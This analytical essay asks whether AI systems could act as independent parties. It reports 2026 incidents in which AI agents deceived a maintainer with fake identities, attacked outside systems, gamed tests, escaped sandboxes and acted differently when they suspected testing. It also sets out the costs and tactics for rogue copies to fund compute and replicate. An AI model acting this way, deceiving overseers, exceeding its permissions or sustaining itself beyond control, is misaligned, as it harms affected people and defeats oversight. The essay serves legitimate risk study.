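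In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone questioned it. The maintainer refused. AISI treats the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. A faulty prompt had led some agents to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution, but others misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. Nobody had specifically told them not to deceive people or to stay away from outside systems.

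Anthropic's newer models also do better on narrower tests. Anthropic reports that, of its production models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 show the least bias in their reasoning on a new test, while Mythos 5 does notably poorly on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. Extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on the new test, which may explain some of the improvement. So this conduct can vary between models from the same developer. These tests measure how often a model misbehaves, but not what it is trying to achieve.

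The main doubt about all such tests is that models often suspect they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites evidence of this suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model. Suspicion can also make models behave worse than they would in a real situation. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models did harm only after stating that their environment was simulated.

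### The case for tools that cut corners

The best evidence for this reading is that the intrusions arose from exercises that people set. Mythos 5 looked for money only to pay for a phone number, which it had concluded it needed to register an account and finish the exercise. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked for days, most of them trying to pass a test.

Their conduct also depended heavily on their instructions and surroundings. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside systems can fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when a model runs with the instructions and software of Codex, its coding product. Opus 4.7 responded to hints about authorisation. If these systems had strong aims of their own, a few lines of text probably wouldn't change their behaviour so much, unless they had learned when to hide those aims.

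This behaviour also has an ordinary explanation in how models are trained. Developers reward models for solving hard problems and sometimes reward cheating by mistake, so the models learn to keep trying and to look for loopholes. On this view, the remedy is better engineering: solvable tasks, explicit limits, monitoring and sandboxes that work.

### The case for aims above instructions

ExploitGym's instructions limited each agent to the named flaw and warned that other methods would fail. The agents understood this and spent days trying to get around it. OpenAI wanted to measure their skill, and a faked pass would have ruined the measurement. So the agents were pursuing a passing score even when it defeated the purpose of the test, not simply pursuing OpenAI's aim by bad means.

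An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that scoring well can become a general motive. Researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 real training environments that allowed cheating, and it became strongly motivated to score well in many different settings. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations, interfered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. Flawed training was enough to produce a model that valued scores above people's safety, though nobody at the company wanted it to have those priorities.

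The agents at OpenAI also gathered resources and helped one another, and some of that help came at the expense of the helper's own task. In METR's sample of 100, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, the sort of useful resources one would expect agents to seek if instrumental convergence holds. OpenAI's explanation, that training in teamwork had generalised too far, may well be right. But an aim that arises by accident in training is still one that nobody chose to give the system, and according to the takeover argument, this is how misaligned aims would begin.

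The evidence fits corner-cutting better for most of what the agents did. Score-seeking falls between the two readings, because developers create it unintentionally through rewards and it can override what they ask for. Even so, OpenAI's agents didn't meet the full definition of an autonomous AI system. The company stopped the tests once it understood what was happening, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models. For the twelve days before that, however, it could have stopped them but didn't know it needed to.

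### How to tell the two apart

The most useful test would look for the same aim across unrelated tasks, including tasks where pursuing it doesn't help. Researchers could give an agent bookkeeping, translation and biology problems, each with a chance to break the rules and secure computing power for later use. The extra power would help with the task in only half the problems. An agent that takes the chance 40% of the time when it helps and 1% when it doesn't is breaking the rules to get its task done. If the figures are 40% and 35%, it seems to want computing power for some other reason.

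Researchers could also test whether a model tries to protect its aims from training. A model might give the answer its trainers expect, instead of the one it believes is right, so that training doesn't change its view. That would serve the aims of later versions of the model rather than the current task, and it could preserve a bad aim as easily as a good one. The test would be to compare the model's answers when it expects them to be used in training with its answers when it doesn't.

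Other observations would help as well:

| What researchers could observe | A system that cuts corners | A system with aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted solution becomes available | Usually takes it | May still break the rules if this serves its aim |
| Its operators state the limits clearly | Usually complies | Complies mainly when breaking them isn't worth the risk |
| The task ends | Has no reason to continue | Keeps working if it can |
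| Its own aim conflicts with the task | Has no such aim | Sometimes sacrifices the task |

By these measures, the OpenAI agents' help for one another is the strongest evidence of an independent aim, because it sometimes continued after the helper's own task had ended and sometimes made the helper fail that task. The best test would be to give the same models unrelated jobs, with no impossible tasks and no messages asking for help, and see whether they still looked for other agents to assist.

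Anthropic found a small example of an aim carrying over in this way. In February 2026 it noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks whose instructions mentioned no reviewer. According to Anthropic, the model had picked up the habit in exercises that did mention one. The company discarded three days of training and changed the exercises. The habit was harmless in itself, but it showed that a concern with pleasing a reviewer could spread to tasks without one.

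Researchers would have to look for such patterns in records of ordinary work as well as in tests, since a model might hide them if it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the periods of its four incidents, for an initial eight weeks. If those transcripts include enough unrelated tasks, METR could check whether the same forbidden aims appear when no exercise calls for them.

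## Whether AI systems could hold power without human support

Even an AI system that clearly had aims of its own would not be a party to the competition if people could simply cut off what it needs to run. It would need model weights, computing power, money, electricity, repairs and eventually new chips. People supply all of these today, but they could cut off some faster than others.

| Need | Who supplies it now | How fast people could cut it off |
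|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model | Minutes on the developer's own machines; never completely once copies are public |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and other owners of data centres | Minutes, once they know which machines to stop |
| Money | Owners and customers, through banks and payment companies | Hours or days for a bank account; perhaps never for cryptocurrency that the system holds itself |
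| Electricity | Power companies | Minutes, though backup generators may last for days |
| Repairs | Technicians and makers of spare parts | Staff can stop work at once, but the machines would fail over months and years |
| New chips | Chip designers and a very small number of factories | An embargo can start at once, but takes years to wear a system down |

The fast measures all depend on somebody knowing where the system is running and wanting to stop it.

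Human companies also depend on resources that others could withdraw. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, some of which compete with them. The law gives them some protection, because they could sue a cloud company that cut them off without cause. An AI system can't sign a contract or sue in its own name, so it would need a person or a company to do this for it.

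### Who owns the hardware

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The H100 is an older Nvidia processor that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

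Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022. These companies are still buying more, and worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

Five leading laboratories together use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory with 1 million and SpaceX's AI division with 0.6 million. Their combined use was about 6.1 million. The world total had passed 15 million by January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million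 H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

This concentration would make it hard for an AI system to gather a lot of computing power without the consent of a few companies. It is a much weaker obstacle to a small system. If the five largest owners all shut a system out, other owners would still have more than 4 million H100-equivalents, and one copy of a capable model might need about 20.

### What a large effort takes

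OpenAI's 88-hour run of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem gives an idea of how much hardware an ambitious AI project can need. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models write, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). That is about 410,000 tokens a second. The developers of vLLM, free software for running AI models, got 370 tokens a second for a single user from Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on 16 recent Nvidia processors. At that speed, 130 billion tokens would take 11 years. The same processors could finish much sooner by serving many users at once, but probably not in four days.

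OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million at the same price. At the rental prices listed in November, $6.5 million would rent about 8,000 Nvidia B300 processors for 88 hours. This is only a rough guide to the hardware used, because OpenAI ran a stronger internal model whose running costs it has not published.

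A new customer who tried to rent 8,000 processors at short notice would attract attention, and that many might not be available. OpenAI already had the capacity. Its staff also chose the problems, moved agents from other problems after an unexpected success with some related equations, passed useful findings between groups and switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. The agents found the proof, but OpenAI or the companies that rent it the machines could have stopped them at any time.

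### What one copy costs to run

A single copy needs much less. For Kimi K3, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends either eight B300 processors, on which the model barely fits, or at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. The smaller Kimi K2.6 runs on eight MI300X processors from Nvidia's rival AMD. The table assumes rental for a full year (8,760 hours) at the median prices for November 2026 in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

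| Model and hardware | Price per processor-hour | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on eight MI300Xs | $2.92 | $205,000 |
| Kimi K3 on eight B300s, reserved in advance | $5.02 | $352,000 |
| Kimi K3 on eight B300s, on demand | $9.32 | $653,000 |
| Kimi K3 on 16 B200s, on demand | $7.99 | $1,120,000 |

Storage and networking would add to these costs. Prices also change quickly. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour, which would raise the yearly cost to $760,000. Reserving processors is cheaper, but providers often want part of the money up front. Processors are also scarce. Sarı could confirm that only 10% of B300 listings were available, and SemiAnalysis recorded on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

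Getting enough electricity is a small problem for one copy of an AI system. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as 11 average American homes, so it could run in a workshop with a good electrical connection. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 needed 1.9 gigawatts, too much to hide from a power company.

### What AI agents have earned

In public trials, AI agents have earned far less than these sums. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, managing stock and setting prices. Claude's pricing was naive, so for a second phase Anthropic used newer models and added an AI manager to supervise the shopkeeper, according to The Decoder. The business opened branches in New York and London, and Anthropic reports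 that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

The shop still earned very little. AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's report, mentions revenue of $408.75 in one day and a quarterly target of $15,000, of which the business had reached $2,649. Meeting the target every quarter would bring in $60,000 a year before the cost of stock, less than a third of the lowest figure in the table. The shop also paid no rent, sold to friendly Anthropic employees and did not pay for the processors that Claude ran on. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs has since moved on to AI-run stores and cafes. Even a profitable cafe would have to earn a great deal to rent eight B300s.

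However, an AI system that needed money would probably do better at programming than at running a shop. The best models can complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and one server can run many agents at once. If a server with eight B300 chips ran 30 agents, each agent would have to earn about $22,000 a year to cover the server's cost, a small fraction of a programmer's salary. The agents would still need to find customers, pass identity checks and keep their accounts open. Fraud or extortion might pay better, but would give the police a reason to look for them.

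A group of independent copies also has to replace the copies that people find and shut down. Suppose a copy earns $R$ a month and costs $C$ a month to run, and that starting another copy takes $K$. It can then pay for a new copy every

$$\frac{K}{R-C}$$

months. The group grows only if the average copy survives longer than that. Renting eight B300s on demand costs about $54,000 a month. If a new copy needs one month's rent in advance and each copy earns $60,000 a month, a copy can pay for another every nine months, so the group dies out if people usually find copies within half a year. If each copy earns $108,000, it can pay for another every month, and investigators would have to work very fast. Modest improvements in earning power could therefore turn a nuisance that fades away into one that spreads.

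### Tests of acquiring resources and surviving

Researchers have tested many of the skills an AI system would need to hold power without human support. *RepliBench*, published in 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, copying a model onto new machines and staying there. The best of the five models tested scored above 50% in 15 families when it had ten attempts at each task. The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread by themselves and extract weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would keep running reliably. The paper concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but were improving rapidly.

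The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results. Success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in the third quarter of 2025, but only in controlled, simplified environments. These results are more than a year old and predate the models behind the intrusions of summer 2026, so they are poor evidence that today's models could not sustain themselves.

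*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that 11 of 32 AI systems managed to copy themselves. The researchers supplied the computing power because they treated acquiring resources as a separate ability. Copying files to a machine that somebody else has paid for is easier than acquiring the machine. None of these evaluations had a model earn real money, rent its own servers and stay online for months while people tried to remove it, so they can't show whether a model with these separate skills could operate independently.

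### Help from people

People who expect AI systems to become parties can reply that much of this support is easy to obtain. Open-weight models remove the need to steal weights. A system built on one would face defenders with better AI, but a copy can survive without being the strongest model. This reply is convincing about weights, which are the only item on the list that nobody can take back once they are released.

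Computing power is harder to get, but a system could rent it under a false name or steal it. Stolen machines would cost the system nothing to run, so the calculation above would depend almost entirely on how quickly the owners noticed. Eight B300s are only about a millionth of the world's AI computing power, and a busy company might not notice the theft for a while. But this reply explains survival much better than power, because hiding gets harder with size. A system that stays small may survive without mattering to any government, while one that runs thousands of processors leaves bills, heat and network traffic in several places.

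A system could also pay or persuade people to help. A single willing person can pass an identity check, open a bank account, sign a lease and replace a broken part. The smuggling of chips into China shows how much people will do for money, even when a determined government tries to stop them. An AI system that needed such people could still count as a party, since rebel armies and states also depend on others, such as farmers and taxpayers. The test is whether opponents can make all the helpers stop at once. An AI system that could always replace a helper who quit or went to prison might hold resources that others could not withdraw, though it would still have to trust people who could betray it for a reward.

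The most convincing reply is that a useful system does not need to escape, because its owner will keep it running. The owner pays for the electricity, hires the technicians, buys new chips, and protects the system from thieves and perhaps from regulators. Suppose a company earns $10 million a month from a system that has a 1% chance each month of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a month, so the system should be switched off. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of any damage, it still expects to make $5 million a month, so it could leave the system on even if it fully understood the danger.

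That system would have more computing power than any escaped system could rent, but only for as long as its owner and the government allowed. In the years to 2030, this seems a more likely way for an AI system to gain lasting influence than escaping and running on stolen servers. The owner's judgement and the penalties the owner faces therefore matter at least as much as the strength of the sandbox.

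### Robots and chip factories

Robots could eventually replace the technicians. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in the most recent year counted and the United States installed 34,200. But most industrial robots repeat a few movements in a place that engineers have arranged for them. Keeping a data centre running takes more varied work, such as tracing a leak, replacing a power supply or repairing a cable in a trench, so these figures are weak evidence of how soon robots could do it.

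An AI system that lost its technicians could keep running for a while. If a tenth of its processors failed every year, it would still have about half of them after six and a half years. The bigger problem would be falling behind its rivals. The computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If that pace continued, a system with no new chips would fall behind by a factor of about 36 in three years, even if none of its processors failed.

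New chips are the hardest thing for AI systems to get without people. Stanford HAI reports that a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all of the computing power for advanced AI models. These chips also need advanced memory and packaging, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain. Automating the foundry would not be enough, because it depends on machines, chemicals and spare parts from many other companies. If making a chip took 1,000 essential inputs and robots could supply 990 of them, people could still stop production by withholding any one of the other ten.

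Full independence by 2030 therefore looks very unlikely. A chip factory takes years to build and equip, and the robots to run it would have to come from factories that people control. More capable AI could speed up the design of both, but it would still have to persuade people to build them. Unless governments handed an AI system factories, as they do in *AI 2027*, it would have to bring together industries from more than one country, because no single country has them all. The United States holds most of the AI computing power but installs few robots, while China has the robots and plenty of spare electricity but is short of advanced chips.

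## How governments would deal with an AI attacker that nobody commands

An AI system is a party only if others have to take it into account, so its status depends partly on how governments treat it. American planners have begun to allow for the possibility that an AI system could be a party. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) listed five problems RAND had identified: a decisive "wonder weapon", a shift in the balance of power, amateurs who can build dangerous weapons, "artificial entities", and a race so tense that it leads to war. Mitre uses "artificial entities" to mean AGI autonomous enough to be "considered an independent actor on the global stage", such as a system that breaks out onto the internet and resists being turned off. In the other four problems, the opponents are people. Mitre also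 urged the government to plan for a loss of control.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has simulated such a crisis with officials and analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response.

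In the first turn, an attack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Players don't know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

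Every group argued in the first turn about whether China was behind the attack, because their response depended almost entirely on the answer. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a runaway AI system, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading. Players saw these responses as incompatible, since a government can hardly mobilise against Beijing while asking it to cooperate closely on technical work.

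Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to act more aggressively. This is worrying because that uncertainty would be greatest in the first days, when they would know least about who had attacked them.

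After the second briefing, every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but players were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology and to know how to communicate with them. They also wanted a back channel to China that both sides had set up before the crisis. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so an ordinary hotline might not work.

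The exercise is better evidence of what Americans in these jobs would ask for than of what would work. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND also scripted the cause and told players what it was after a week, whereas real investigators might never be certain. Nobody played China or the AI agents, so the exercise couldn't show whether Beijing would have helped or whether any response would have stopped the attack. RAND's later European exercises had a larger share of officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

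Beliefs about the opponent also shaped policy towards China in an exercise without an attack. *Infinite Potential*, a companion report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), describes six runs of the exercise, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

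### Telling whose agent it is

A lack of human commands is weak evidence that nobody is in charge of an AI attacker. Agents working for a state, for criminals or for nobody could all use the same model, stolen passwords and rented servers. Investigators used to look for human habits, such as working hours or a language used in the code, but an agent that runs for weeks without instructions shows few of them. States also have a reason to give their agents more independence, because investigators might trace any message from an operator. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably by a Chinese state group, in which AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work.

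Suppose investigators initially give a 50% chance that a state is behind an attack, 30% that criminals are, and 20% that nobody is. They then search the captured servers and find no trace of human orders. If they would find no trace in 90% of attacks that nobody commands and 60% of attacks that somebody commands, the chance that nobody commands this one rises only from 20% to about 27%. The evidence would be even weaker if states hid their orders better.

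After the July intrusion, Hugging Face could work out how the attack unfolded but not whose model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confidently attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, whose actions the company had reconstructed from more than 17,000 recorded events. But Hugging Face didn't know which model the agents used, and it had reported the intrusion to the police. Five days passed before OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face then accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. If the agents had come from a Chinese military laboratory and hit an American power company, the United States could have decided to retaliate within those five days, and Beijing would have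 had less reason to admit that the agents were its own.

Identifying the model used in an attack doesn't show who ordered it, because the model may be an open-weight or stolen copy. To find out whether anyone ordered the attack, investigators would need records from the machines where the agents started, and those machines probably belong to the suspect.

A state could release agents with no link back to its operators, wait for the damage and then claim that a research model had escaped. Admitting to carelessness would be embarrassing and might lead to claims for compensation, but it would be far better for the state than admitting to an attack. Russia used a similar disguise in 2017, when its military hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data while posing as criminal ransomware. It spread so widely that it also hit Russian companies, and the American and British governments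 took about eight months to blame Russia publicly. An innocent state whose system really had escaped would struggle to be believed, because a guilty state would say the same thing.

A government could make its report of an escaped AI more believable by handing over what a guilty state would want to hide, such as training records, server logs and a copy of the model. Reporting the escape before any damage occurs would also help, since a state planning an attack would be reluctant to warn its victim. But the records might reveal military secrets, and the government would have to decide within hours whether to share them.

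### Holding the owner responsible

Once investigators know where a system came from, the simplest approach is to hold its owner responsible for what it does. Courts already do this with software. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread much further than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors did not need to prove he had meant to cause the damage. This kind of liability also gives owners a reason to prevent escapes. The draft SAFE AI Act would apply it to developers whose models cause harm that nobody intended.

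A state can be responsible under international law for an attack even when nobody can prove who ordered it. In 1946 mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. A government that knew an AI system was attacking others from data centres on its territory, and neither stopped it nor warned anyone, would be in a similar position. But Albania didn't pay compensation until the 1990s, and a nuclear power could refuse for longer.

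Liability works only while the system has an owner who can pay damages or stop it. If copies of an open-weight model are running on stolen machines in 30 countries, the person who started the first copy may be bankrupt, dead or unknown. Punishing that person might deter others, but it wouldn't end the attack.

### A hazard that rivals share

Governments could then act together against the system, as they would against an epidemic or a large oil spill. They could exchange samples of its code, warn each other about the flaws it exploits and shut down infected data centres at the same time. Each of these steps would have drawbacks. For example, a government that reveals which flaws the system exploited may no longer be able to use them for its own spying. Cooperation would also be harder if one country suffered much more than the other. RAND's players wanted China's help against the agents but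 also wanted ways to deter it from taking advantage of the crisis.

The United States and China have made several statements that bear on this, with very different standing:

| Date | Substance | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping |
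| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | A White House fact sheet and a list published by Chinese state media |
| 19 November 2026 | AI should stay under human control | Xi's position at the Shenzhen talks, as reported |
| 20 November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | A spoken account by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

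None of these is a treaty. The September commitments are the firmest recent ones, because both governments put them in writing after Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both the dialogue and the channel, and says the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the English version of the Chinese list calls it AI.

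The November claim about military decisions has less evidence behind it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the agreement to CNBC after returning from Shenzhen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Voice of America found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks, and that neither side has explained how it would work. As quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), Bessent spoke of involving humans in decisions that AI makes. This is weaker than saying that humans should make the decisions, and would allow an officer to spend only 20 seconds approving a target.

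In Shenzhen, Trump publicly opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to deal with its security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An essay published that month in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further than Xi. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes Chinese officials more likely to take a report of a runaway system seriously, although it doesn't commit the government to anything.

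Promises about nuclear weapons and military decisions concern AI systems that somebody commands. Only the incident channel could deal directly with a system that nobody commands, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar rule for AI could require governments to notify each other whenever a developer loses track of a copy of a frontier model or finds its agents in a foreign network. Each government would first need its own companies to report such incidents quickly. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face about an incident, as Tom's Hardware noted, even though both companies are American.

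### Bargaining with the system

If people can neither find a responsible owner nor shut an AI system down, they might have to make a deal with the system. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should prepare for this before any war begins, to protect people rather than for the welfare of AI. They expect some advanced systems to be misaligned, and they model the conflict between people and such a system as a prisoner's dilemma. People would want to shut the system down or retrain it, the system would want to prevent this, and each side would do best by disabling the other first.

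Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the basic economic rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They think that only protecting AI systems from harm, as cruelty laws protect animals, would do little. With economic rights, a system could earn money from people and spend it on its own aims, so both sides would lose if the trade stopped. They prefer many small deals to one large treaty, because neither side can gain much by cheating on a small deal and each can stop trading with a partner that cheats.

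A simple example shows how trade could change the choice. Say a surprise attack is worth 100 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, a war in which both attack is worth 20 to each, and leaving each other alone is worth 50 to each. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does. Now let trade add 10 a year for each side, with a probability $p$ each year that it continues into the next. Peace is worth

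$$50 + \frac{10}{1-p},$$

which exceeds 100 when $p$ is above 0.8. Each side would then prefer peace if it expected the other to keep it, though it would still fight an opponent that was already attacking.

A system whose developer can delete it at any time has little reason to think $p$ is that high. Rights that courts enforce could raise $p$, but only by limiting what the developer may do. Under the proposal, people would therefore give up some control over AI systems so that the systems have less reason to fight. That could be a good exchange if people could not stop the system anyway, but if they can still correct it, granting it rights would create the party they fear, because property that courts protect is a resource that others cannot simply withdraw.

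Trade may also keep the peace only for a while. Rapid shifts in power would strain these deals, just as they would strain deals between AI systems. A system that no longer needs anything people produce also has less to lose by attacking. It is also unclear whom a contract would bind. If one of 10,000 identical copies breaks an agreement, a court would have to decide whether to punish that copy, all of them or none.

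Pope Leo XIV objects on different grounds. On 30 October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. In practice, a company could register a dangerous system as a legal person with a small bank account, so that victims would have to sue the system instead of the company. More than 150 experts raised a similar objection in 2018, after the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status for sophisticated robots. A legislature could partly answer this objection by keeping the developer liable for whatever the system could not pay, but the developer would then be paying for harm done by a system it no longer had the right to control.

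Salib and Goldstein's proposal would do little for the advisers in RAND's exercise, who faced agents that had already killed people and offered no terms. A government could still try to talk to such agents without granting them rights, as police negotiators talk to kidnappers. It might learn what the agents wanted and gain time to protect its power stations, though any concession could encourage the next attacker. It would have to check who was answering, because a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could pose as the AI. As a test, it could ask for the attack on one city to stop for an hour of the government's choosing. If the attack stopped on time, the government would know that it was talking to whoever controlled the agents, but not whether that was a person or the AI itself.
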